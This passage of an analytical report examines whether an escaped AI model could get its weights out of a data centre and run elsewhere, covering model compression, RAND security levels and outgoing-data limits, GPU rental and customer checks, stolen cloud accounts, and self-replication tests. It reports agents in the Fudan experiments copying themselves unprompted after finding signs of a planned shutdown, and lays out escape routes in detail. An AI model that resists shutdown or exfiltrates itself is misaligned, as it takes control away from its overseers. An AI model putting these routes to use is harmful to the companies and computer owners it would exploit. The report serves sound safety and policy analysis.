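The student came fairly close to its teacher in mathematics, at least on the older competition. It was 20 points behind in science, where it did no better than Alibaba's model. One likely reason is that science questions depend more on stored facts. Li assumed two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter when estimating model sizes. At that rate, 8 billion parameters can hold at most 4 GB of facts, however good the teacher is.

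Distillation reduces the hardware requirement far more than quantization can. At 4 bits, the teacher's weights would take up about 336 GB and the student's about 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

### Is the smaller model still the same model?

For most purposes, a quantized copy can be treated as the same model as the original. In tests by Jang and colleagues, even the Gemma model, which quantization affected badly, mostly made the same mistakes as before, but more often. When the 4-bit version called tools that didn't exist, only 0.18% of those calls used a tool name that the 16-bit version had never tried.

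A distilled student is a different model from its teacher, with different weights and often a different design, and it may have started out at another company. The same is true of an open-weight model that an agent downloads as a substitute. Either can still continue the agent's task, because the harness can pass it the agent's instructions and notes. It can follow those instructions, though perhaps badly, without having inherited any goals through training.

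The difference matters to the hardware argument when the danger comes from abilities that only the large model has. Jeff Watkins was talking about Mythos, so the small models that have replicated in tests don't prove him wrong, and an 8-billion-parameter student on a laptop wouldn't either. The difference also matters to a company cleaning up after an escape. The company can look for copies of its own weights, but there may be none to find if the agent has switched to a public model.

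Whether the original model or a weaker substitute breaks into a computer matters much less when the substitute is good enough to do the damage, because the computer's owner is harmed either way. The relevant hardware requirement is then that of the smallest model that can do the damage, rather than that of the frontier model.

### How quickly capability reaches smaller hardware

The smallest model that can do a given job keeps getting smaller. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with the best open models that fit on a single gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, priced at under $2,500. On average, the small models trailed the frontier by 6.3 to 7.4 months on three measures based on knowledge and reasoning tests, and by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

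Epoch already assumed 4-bit weights, so quantizing to 4 bits would not shorten the lag. It also assumed a context of only 8,000 tokens. DeepSWE tasks have a median context of 92,000 tokens, and the cache for that would leave much less room on the card for the model, so the lag for long agent tasks is probably longer than Epoch estimated. Epoch also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, which would make the measured lag too short.

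Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its work on the subject, lists no later estimate for consumer GPUs, but Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores allow a rough comparison for 2026. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a gaming card once quantized, scored 62.6% in Kim's tests at full precision. K3 and the leading closed models of that summer scored about 88%. The 25-point gap is approximate because the harnesses may have differed and Kim used only 82 tasks.

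Someone with an eight-GPU server can get closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long before December 3 a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on that date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at the same precision it needs less than half as much memory as K3.1 Pro.

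Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and the most worrying escape might well involve a model that its developer hasn't released. The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. But *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. The post adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to run the open models, and those companies sometimes run them badly.

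Hacking ability is more relevant to escape than general scores, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch, October 2026) found that closed models had reached the score of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is made by the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models had found a gap of six to ten months.

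An important ability can spread within half a year. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated working exploits by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's tests support their finding. Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, for roughly $1,000 per exploit.

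### The frontier moves too

These lags measure how long other developers take to train smaller or more accessible models that match a frontier model's scores. Claude Fable 5 itself will still need about as much memory in 2027 as it does now, unless someone finds a better way to compress it. The newer models wouldn't make a stolen copy of Fable 5 easier to run, but an agent willing to switch models could use one of them instead.

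If the models that run on gaming GPUs stay nine months behind the frontier, an ability that first appears at the frontier in January will reach gaming GPUs in October. By then the frontier will have advanced another nine months, so hardware requirements will restrict the newest model as much as they did before.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. For open models, it attributes about a factor of three per year to better algorithms, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. These figures measure the cost of running models, not the memory they need, but they mean an agent with a fixed budget could afford more capable models every year.

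How reassuring the delay is depends on the target's defenses. If breaking into an ordinary company takes a fixed level of skill, the barrier only delays the threat, and the company has to improve its security in the meantime. If defenders keep up with the newest models and use them well, an escaped agent on small hardware would always have older capabilities than theirs. The size of their advantage depends on how fast frontier models improve. The average four-month gap that Epoch AI measured in early 2026 was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

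## How hard is it to move the weights out of a data centre?

To run outside its data centre, a model needs enough memory and chips elsewhere, and its weights have to get there. Only the hardware is an obstacle for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, whose weights are already public. For a hosted model such as Claude or GPT, the difficulty of moving the weights depends on how well the developer guards them, and this may well be harder than finding the hardware.

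### How long the transfer takes

The time a transfer needs is a simple division:

*seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ network speed in bits per second*

K3's files total 1.56 TB, or about 12.5 trillion bits. Sending them would take about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, which a fast office connection provides, and 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a common speed in data centres. These figures are realistic, since Hyperstack's machines each downloaded K3 in about half an hour, or at roughly 7 gigabits per second. Even a 30 TB file, about the size GPT-5.5 would be at the top of Li's range if every weight were stored at 16 bits, would take less than three days at 1 gigabit per second.

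The division assumes that the sender can read the file, has an open connection to the outside and can keep sending until the transfer finishes. In a guarded data centre, none of these is guaranteed.

To copy the weights, an agent would first need to run commands on a machine that can reach the file, under an account with permission to read it. Most employees don't need that permission, since a company can let them use the model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

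Encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key. But GPUs can't do arithmetic on encrypted weights, so ordinary encryption protects the weights only in storage and on the network, not while the model is running. Confidential computing narrows this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read.

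Limits on outgoing data work because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU and about four bytes per token, a busy eight-GPU machine sends out 64 kilobytes of text a second. If the network held the machine to that rate, 1.56 TB of weights would take about nine months to leave. The limit has to apply to each machine separately, because a company's whole fleet sends out over a thousand times as much. It would also have to be looser for a model that produces images or video. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed far more for transfer than for running, although their main tests used models of only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A cautious developer would therefore set the limit well below what the full file size suggests.

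Finally, alarms help only if a person or a program cuts the connection in time. But the defender has until near the end of the transfer, since a model missing a third of its layers doesn't work.

### RAND's security levels

The usual yardstick for all this is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover of the building, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. They then sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each:

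| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; tracking of every copy |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through interfaces that make copying hard; automated detection of unusual activity |
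| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; limits on outgoing data enforced in hardware |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

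RAND judged that a system at any of the first four levels could "likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop. For SL5, it said only that someone could plausibly claim this, and added, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." SL5 is hard to reach because a hosted model has to be online to serve its customers, and RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practices could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

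The upper levels are also much less certain than the lower ones. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. For the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The protection at any level also depends on the least secure route to the weights, so a company could guard its main store very well and still lose the weights through a less well-guarded second copy.

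This goal is still hard to reach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, ranks protecting weights against the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a detailed standard for the top level, appeared only in May, two years after RAND coined the term "SL5".

RAND designed its security levels with human thieves in mind. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter essay on the same problem, lists a model that exfiltrates itself as a separate threat, and it is unclear where such a model belongs on RAND's scale. An agent that works inside the company with an employee's permissions resembles an insider, which SL3 is meant to stop. But RAND expected attackers to have a large supply of zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't know about yet) only at SL4, and since Claude Mythos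 Preview, models have been able to build sophisticated exploits themselves. However, an agent can't climb a fence or plant a device in a server room, and the company can log every command it gives. SL3 is probably too weak for a very capable model, though much of what SL5 adds is meant to stop people.

### What the companies have said about their own security

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including rules that two people must authorise access to the weights and that staff computers may run only approved programs. It had also begun to limit outgoing traffic from where it stores the weights, so that the size of the file would make it harder to move out.

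In May 2025, Anthropic called these limits "preliminary". It expected them to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. The controls as a whole were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing, which roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3.

The most recent outside assessment is less favourable. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the precise rating, but Brianna Rosen,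 a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, also told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic's own account is similar. According to Faisal, the company wrote in a risk report that August that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Opus 4 or better. It said that sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together new zero-days, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no other frontier developer met the bar either. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company that excludes sophisticated ones can hardly claim to meet it in full. The exclusion also matters for self-exfiltration, because a skilled agent with staff permissions would be hard to distinguish from a sophisticated insider.

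Better security slows the companies down, which helps explain the gap. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that, in Rosen's view, it would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees near sensitive information. All of these could slow the development of new models. RAND's experts had already disagreed about limiting employees' access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company drastically cut the number of people with access, perhaps to a few dozen, while others found that unnecessary or unworkable.

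Even SL2, one of the lower security levels, rules out keeping weights on researchers' own machines. But in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep them there, including on laptops. The speaker expects this to become rarer.

Outsiders have also got into the companies' systems. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. A break-in like this suggests weaknesses in the outer defences, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the weights.

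A few contractors at Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took weights or breached the core networks. Anthropic fixed the flaw on the day it confirmed it, but learned of it only from an outside tip, after it had been open for several weeks. If a company were that slow to detect its weights being copied out, a transfer lasting a few hours would finish long before anyone noticed. Detection ought to be much faster for weights, since a company has far more reason to watch them than a contractor's account.

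RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company, and someone with legitimate access passed them on. The size of the files did not prevent this.

### Would anyone notice?

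Security experts commenting on Palisade's tests told Live Science that size was the biggest practical problem for a self-replicating model. They thought that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Jamieson O'Reilly made the same point, and RAND also assumed that the size of frontier models would make theft easier to spot or prevent.

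But large transfers are routine in AI infrastructure. Hyperstack's four machines downloaded more than 6 TB in total to start one copy of K3. Companies that train models also save snapshots of the weights during training, and companies that serve a model from several data centres have to send the weights to each one. An alarm triggered by every transfer of a few hundred gigabytes would go off constantly, and staff would soon ignore it.

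The strength of this reply depends on where the traffic is going. Huge amounts of data flow into an AI data centre and between its machines, but inference servers mostly send the outside world answers to customers. A terabyte going from one of these servers to an unfamiliar address would be unusual even at a company that moves terabytes all day. The experts' objection is therefore stronger for a developer that knows its normal outgoing traffic than for an ordinary business that owns a few GPUs and hardly monitors its network. At the receiving end, a large download may not look unusual, since anyone who sets up an open-weight model starts with one.

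RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some called them incredibly useful and thought they would hardly disturb legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. Anthropic has kept a large service running with such limits in place, which counts somewhat against the second group. It also said that introducing them had forced it to find out how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. But its announcement gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to move the weights out.

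Weights are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets in one way, because nobody can pass on a terabyte of numbers in conversation. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that someone can pass on an idea behind a model in a short conversation.

The developer's security is the main thing that keeps the weights in the data centre, and the hardware argument depends on it when it assumes that nobody can move them unnoticed. One misconfigured account can remove that protection, while the amount of memory a model needs stays the same. A human thief who can get past the security is also likely to have the hardware. The attackers most likely to get past SL3 are governments, and a government that can steal a frontier model can certainly find a few eight-GPU machines to run it on. A model that got its own weights out without human help would still have to find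 the machines.

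## Could an escaped model rent the hardware it needs?

People who need a few large GPUs usually rent them by the hour over the internet. At late-2026 prices, a machine that can run Kimi K3 costs about $2,100 a day, and a single GPU that can run a much smaller model costs about $66 a day. Plenty of small businesses spend that much, so an escaped model with some income could afford hardware. Becoming and remaining a customer would probably be harder, because the seller may want to know who is paying and can switch the machine off at any time.

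### What GPUs rent for

Sellers usually quote a price per GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour. On November 28, the price was $10.85 for Nvidia's B300 and $9.52 for the B200, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A machine with eight B300s, which is enough for K3, therefore costs about $87 an hour.

The older H100 is much cheaper. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for mid-October. An index of actual deals at neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, was at $2.74, while the median price advertised by 34 providers was $3.53. At these prices, eight H100s would cost about $22 to $28 an hour.

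Some offers are far cheaper. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a constantly updated table covering more than 35 providers, has listed B300s from $3.51 and H100s from 16 cents. The lowest price on such a list is often for a machine that the owner can take back at short notice, so it is a poor guide to the cost of running a model all year.

The sellers on GPUTable's list include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, specialists such as Lambda, and marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where owners rent out their own machines. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, citing brokers, that AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers too.

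GPUs were hard to get for much of 2026. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that publishes GPU price data, reports that customers were renting 74% of the listed on-demand capacity of A100s, a chip from 2020, in March. By September they were renting 90%, although sellers had added 13% more capacity. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) notes that rental prices rose over the year while the price of tokens from hosted models plunged.

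The shortage then eased. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that SpaceX, which rents out chips in its AI data centers, cut its price for the generation that includes the B200 and B300 from $15.50 to about $11. But the B200's price rose 4.7% in the last week of November, so the glut had not reached the whole market.

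### What one copy costs to run

The table gives the cost of running one copy continuously. The small model is Qwen3.8-27B, which takes up 55.6 GB uncompressed, so it fits on one 80 GB H100 with room left for its cache.

| Model | Hardware | Per GPU-hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 H100, actual deals | $2.74 | $66 | $24,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | $85 | $31,000 |
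| Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | $10.85 | $2,083 | $760,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 H100s, actual deals | $2.74 | $2,104 | $768,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 B200s | $9.52 | $3,656 | $1,334,000 |

Renting one H100 for a year costs about as much as paying a full-time worker $11.50 an hour. Running K3 for a year costs roughly what an American company spends on four or five software engineers, including their benefits. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but it is an ordinary expense for a firm with a few dozen employees. Even at SpaceX's earlier price of $15.50 per GPU-hour, running K3 on eight GPUs would have cost about $1.1 million a year.

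Price matters more for the largest models. If GPT-5.5 is as big as the top of Li's range and OpenAI stores it at 16 bits, one copy would need 14 eight-GPU machines, which would cost about $10.6 million a year to rent. If it matches Li's central estimate and is stored at 4 bits, two of these machines would be enough, at about $1.5 million a year.

Customers who commit for longer pay less. Ornn estimates that a B300 costs about 19% less per hour on a one-year contract than on a one-month contract, and about 39% less on a three-year contract. An escaped model would have trouble getting these discounts, because a seller who agrees to a three-year price wants some assurance that the customer will still be paying in the third year.

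Renting a whole machine for one agent is also a very expensive way to generate tokens. In vLLM's test, eight GPUs of the B300's generation generated 111 tokens a second for a single user. At $87 an hour, that is about $217 per million tokens. A busy provider that gets 2,000 tokens a second from each GPU pays about $1.50 per million on the same hardware. The escaped copy could lower its cost per token by running many agents at once, but it would still be competing with providers that keep their machines busy.

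An escaped copy that had to earn its rent would need to offer something that hosted models don't, or make its money illegally, because anyone who wants ordinary AI work done can buy it at the low token prices that Phillips describes. If the agent could manage with an open-weight model, buying tokens from a company that hosts one would usually be cheaper than renting a machine. Ornn reports that several popular open-weight models each have 18 to 22 providers. Renting makes most sense for a model that no provider offers, such as a stolen frontier model.

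### What sellers check

An AI model has no legal identity, so it can't open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name. Banks normally identify the person or company behind a payment card, so a cloud company that requires a card benefits from the bank's check even if it does none of its own. Sellers also have a commercial reason to be careful, because they lose money if a customer uses a machine for a week and the payment turns out to be fraudulent.

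Checks other than payment vary a lot between providers. Large cloud companies usually give new accounts a low limit on GPUs, or none at all, and customers have to ask for more. Some smaller providers ask for very little. Many sellers rent single eight-GPU machines by the hour. Renting a cluster of 14 machines with fast connections between them is more likely to involve a sales team, a credit check and a contract for months or years. Contracts are therefore a bigger obstacle for a model at the top of the size estimates than for K3.

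Providers also look for abuse once a machine is running, and respond to signs of payment fraud or complaints that the machine is attacking other computers. Running a large model around the clock isn't suspicious in itself, since many customers rent GPUs to do that, and providers don't normally inspect which model a customer has loaded. An escaped model is more likely to be caught because of what it does with the machine. If it hacks other companies, its victims can trace the attack to the provider, which can then cut it off. The provider would have much less reason to investigate a copy that quietly did lawful work.

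Shutting down the machine stops that copy of the model, but the agent can start again elsewhere if another copy of the weights exists. Hyperstack took about 40 minutes to download K3 and start it on new machines. Finding another seller and passing its checks could take much longer.

### What the law requires

The United States appears to have no general rule in force that makes cloud companies verify their customers' identities. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a "know your customer" (KYC) rule, which would require American providers of cloud infrastructure and their foreign resellers to collect identifying information, much as banks do. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the rule as a check on foreign customers and lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March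 2025. VoveID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 guide from an identity-verification company, still treats the final rule as forthcoming and says providers would then have a year to comply.

A newer American rule is in force, but it addresses a different problem. BIS (2026) announced it in November to stop companies from renting, through data centers in third countries, chips that they are not allowed to buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of those places.

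The rule took effect on November 19. It defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, while K3 runs on 32. Data centers may learn more about their large customers as they work out whether the rule applies, but the rule doesn't require them to identify someone who rents a few machines.

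Proposals in Congress have the same focus. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority to restrict remote use of controlled chips. It passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the policy research institute IAPS, notes that the Senate version covers only customers tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. A separate bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department but would not require them to, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

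Some other countries have stricter rules on identifying customers. Since 2022, India has required cloud companies and data centers to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact details, as well as their purpose for hiring the service, and to keep the records for years. China has real-name rules for many internet services, and its cloud companies ask customers to verify their identity. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop and use AI systems, but doesn't require cloud companies to check who rents their GPUs. An agent trying to rent hardware would therefore face very different rules depending on the seller's location.

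### How agents have done in tests

AISI has tested whether agents can carry out the steps involved. Its RepliBench, published in April 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

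The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when AISI counted only the hardest versions. The models could start up machines at cloud providers and copy weights out of simple, weakly protected setups. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

These scores are generous, because a task counts as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 7% of its attempts would pass about half the time. Such a low success rate might be good enough for writing a program, which an agent can retry in private, but a seller who sees nine failed applications from the same customer may well refuse the tenth.

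AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two frontier models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves on the new hardware and staying there. They may still have struggled with the identity checks, since the average for obtaining computing power can be high even if one task within it remains difficult.

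AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. The tasks were simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four steps and couldn't retry, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But these results are more than a year old, and Palisade's agents have since installed working copies of a model on computers they had broken into, which is one of the things AISI's agents found hardest. The 2025 scores are therefore weak evidence that a model from late 2026 would fail at the technical steps. They are more useful as a reminder that renting a machine also involves dealing with people and institutions, where programming skill helps less.

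### Could governments close the market to rogue agents?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether an escaped model could rent the hardware it needs. Optimists think it would be fairly easy to stop an agent from paying for computing power, even if it could get money through crime. Sellers are businesses with addresses and bank accounts, so governments can impose duties on them. Large operations are also easier to find, because an agent that rents a thousand machines has many more transactions, suppliers and mistakes to hide than one that rents a single machine.

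The pessimists point out that GPUs are already spread around the world, in data centers and gaming computers, and that nobody has a complete list of who owns them. A government's rules would have to cover the many small sellers as well as the large ones, and other countries might keep looser rules to attract business. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication in its 2024 analysis of rogue agents.

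The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering different outcomes. Some of the pessimists also doubt that rogue agents could get 5% of the world's GPUs or compete with a large legitimate company. They mainly claim that shutting down every copy would be hard. Strict customer checks could keep an operation small without eliminating it, much as checks at banks make money laundering harder and leave records for investigators but don't end it.

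Checks on customers would also work better against large models than small ones. Machines with eight B300s are expensive, fairly new and mostly owned by businesses, so a government could feasibly track who rents them. It could do far less about a model that runs on one gaming card, because millions of people own such cards and rules for cloud companies don't cover home computers. Closing the rental market would be a serious obstacle for a frontier-sized model, provided that the main countries with data centers took part. But checks on new customers do little to stop an agent that gets into someone else's existing account.

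## Could it run on stolen accounts and compromised machines?

An agent that got into someone else's account wouldn't have to pay or prove its identity, because the owner has already passed the seller's checks and gets the bill. It could also break into a machine that has GPUs. Human criminals have done both for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency or to resell access to AI models. Researchers have shown that AI agents can break into test machines and launch working copies of a model on them, though the tests used small models and easy targets.

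### Hardware from other people's cloud accounts

Anyone with a cloud customer's password or access key can start machines in that customer's name. Thieves often use such machines, including ones with GPUs, to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing a lot of arithmetic for small payments. Mining on rented machines usually costs more than it earns, so it mainly appeals to people who won't be paying for the machines.

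The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* describes how Charles Parks defrauded two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million worth of computing and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. He didn't steal anyone's password, but used accounts he had set up through entities he controlled. SC Media's *Cryptojacking scheme nets imprisonment for fraudster* dates the mining to between January and August 2021, so he took more than $14,000 worth of computing a day on average. At late-2026 prices, that much money would rent nearly seven of the eight-GPU machines that can run Kimi K3.

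A stolen account could be more useful to an escaped model than a new one, because an established customer may already have permission to start many GPUs.

But a cloud account supplies only the hardware. The agent would still have to bring the weights, and if they belonged to a hosted model, someone would first have to get them past the developer's security. The copy would also run only until somebody noticed it. Running K3 would add about $2,100 a day to the account owner's bill. A small firm would probably notice that quickly, but a company that spends millions on computing might miss it for weeks.

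### Access to models through other people's accounts

Thieves can also use a stolen account to query a hosted model. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that attackers had stolen cloud credentials from a vulnerable system and used them to try to reach Anthropic's Claude models, which some cloud companies offer. Sysdig thought the attackers planned to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid. It named this kind of theft "LLMjacking".

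Sysdig warned that an attack like this could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) describes this as a worst case in which the thief uses up the account's whole Claude 2 quota in several regions. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that the possible cost had risen to over $100,000 a day by September. Thieves had also started trying to enable models that the account's owner never had. Some used the models themselves, while others sold access to people in sanctioned countries or people a provider had banned.

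Actual losses can be large too. MSSP Alert reports that one victim owed $30,000 after three hours, enough to pay for two weeks on a machine that can run K3.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes an organised version of the same crime. Members of a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected customer credentials exposed on public websites and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own. Microsoft named four developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and sued that December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. A court order then allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected to the group, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. The lawsuit took months, but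 a provider can disable a stolen key without a court order.

Unlike a cloud account, an account with a model provider lets an escaped agent run without obtaining GPUs or model weights, but the provider can read its requests and cut the account off. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) chose open-weight models for their experiments in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* partly for this reason. They point out that if an agent that relies on a hosted model copies itself, the provider can stop both the original and the copy by shutting down the model's server.

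An agent with its own copy of the weights can move to another machine if it loses a stolen cloud account. One that depends on a hosted model can start again with another stolen key, but only while some provider offers a suitable model.

A single agent would be harder to detect from the account's bill than a criminal reselling access. At 111 tokens a second, the speed at which K3 served a single user in vLLM's test, an agent would generate about 9.6 million tokens in a day. At $1.50 per million tokens, this would cost a busy provider about $14. Customers pay more than that, and they also pay for the text the model reads, but the total could still be far below Sysdig's worst case. The provider would then have to recognise the agent from the content of its requests.

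AI agents have used credentials in a real attack too, during the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

### Copying to a machine the agent could already use

Research on self-replication began with machines the agent was allowed to use. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published their first results in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). An agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B copied itself in five of ten trials, and one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in nine.

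The 2025 study tested 32 models in ten trials each. The agent ran in a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and had to copy itself to a second container on the same physical server. The server had eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, seven assigned to the agent's container and one to the target.

Pan and colleagues told the agent to replicate itself and gave it the login details for the target container. The agent had to work out how to copy the weights and harness, install the missing software, start the model, and then start the harness. To make this harder, the researchers had left some necessary packages off the list of software to install. A trial succeeded only if the model and the harness were both running in the new container and answered a greeting. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

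Eleven of the 32 models replicated themselves at least once. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did so in seven of ten trials, and one with 14 billion, small enough to run on a good home computer, did so in three. Models that scored higher on general tests tended to replicate more often. All the models came out in early 2025 or before, so newer models of the same size should do better at the task.

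In one variation, the agent was working on another task when it came across signs that people intended to shut it down. Some agents copied themselves without being told to. This is evidence about whether agents might choose to copy themselves, whereas the main experiment measured only whether they could.

Critics of the 2024 paper objected that the agents had only copied a working installation on the same computer. In a real escape, a model might have to run on unfamiliar machines, split itself across many GPUs, and avoid detection, all of which are much harder. The objection also applies to most of the 2025 study, because the researchers supplied the hardware and the login, and the files never had to cross a monitored network.

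Another objection was that copying alone doesn't make an AI dangerous. Someone could put a language model in an ordinary computer virus, which would spread the model without the model doing anything. The critics thought a self-replicating AI should worry people only if the model caused serious harm or helped the virus spread. This is a good point, especially given the hardware a model needs. An ordinary virus is tiny and runs on almost any computer. Adding a model makes it thousands of times larger and much harder to run, so the model has to get the virus into enough extra machines to make up for that.

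The Fudan experiments show that an agent can install and start a small model. They don't show whether an agent could get into the machine in the first place.

### Breaking in first

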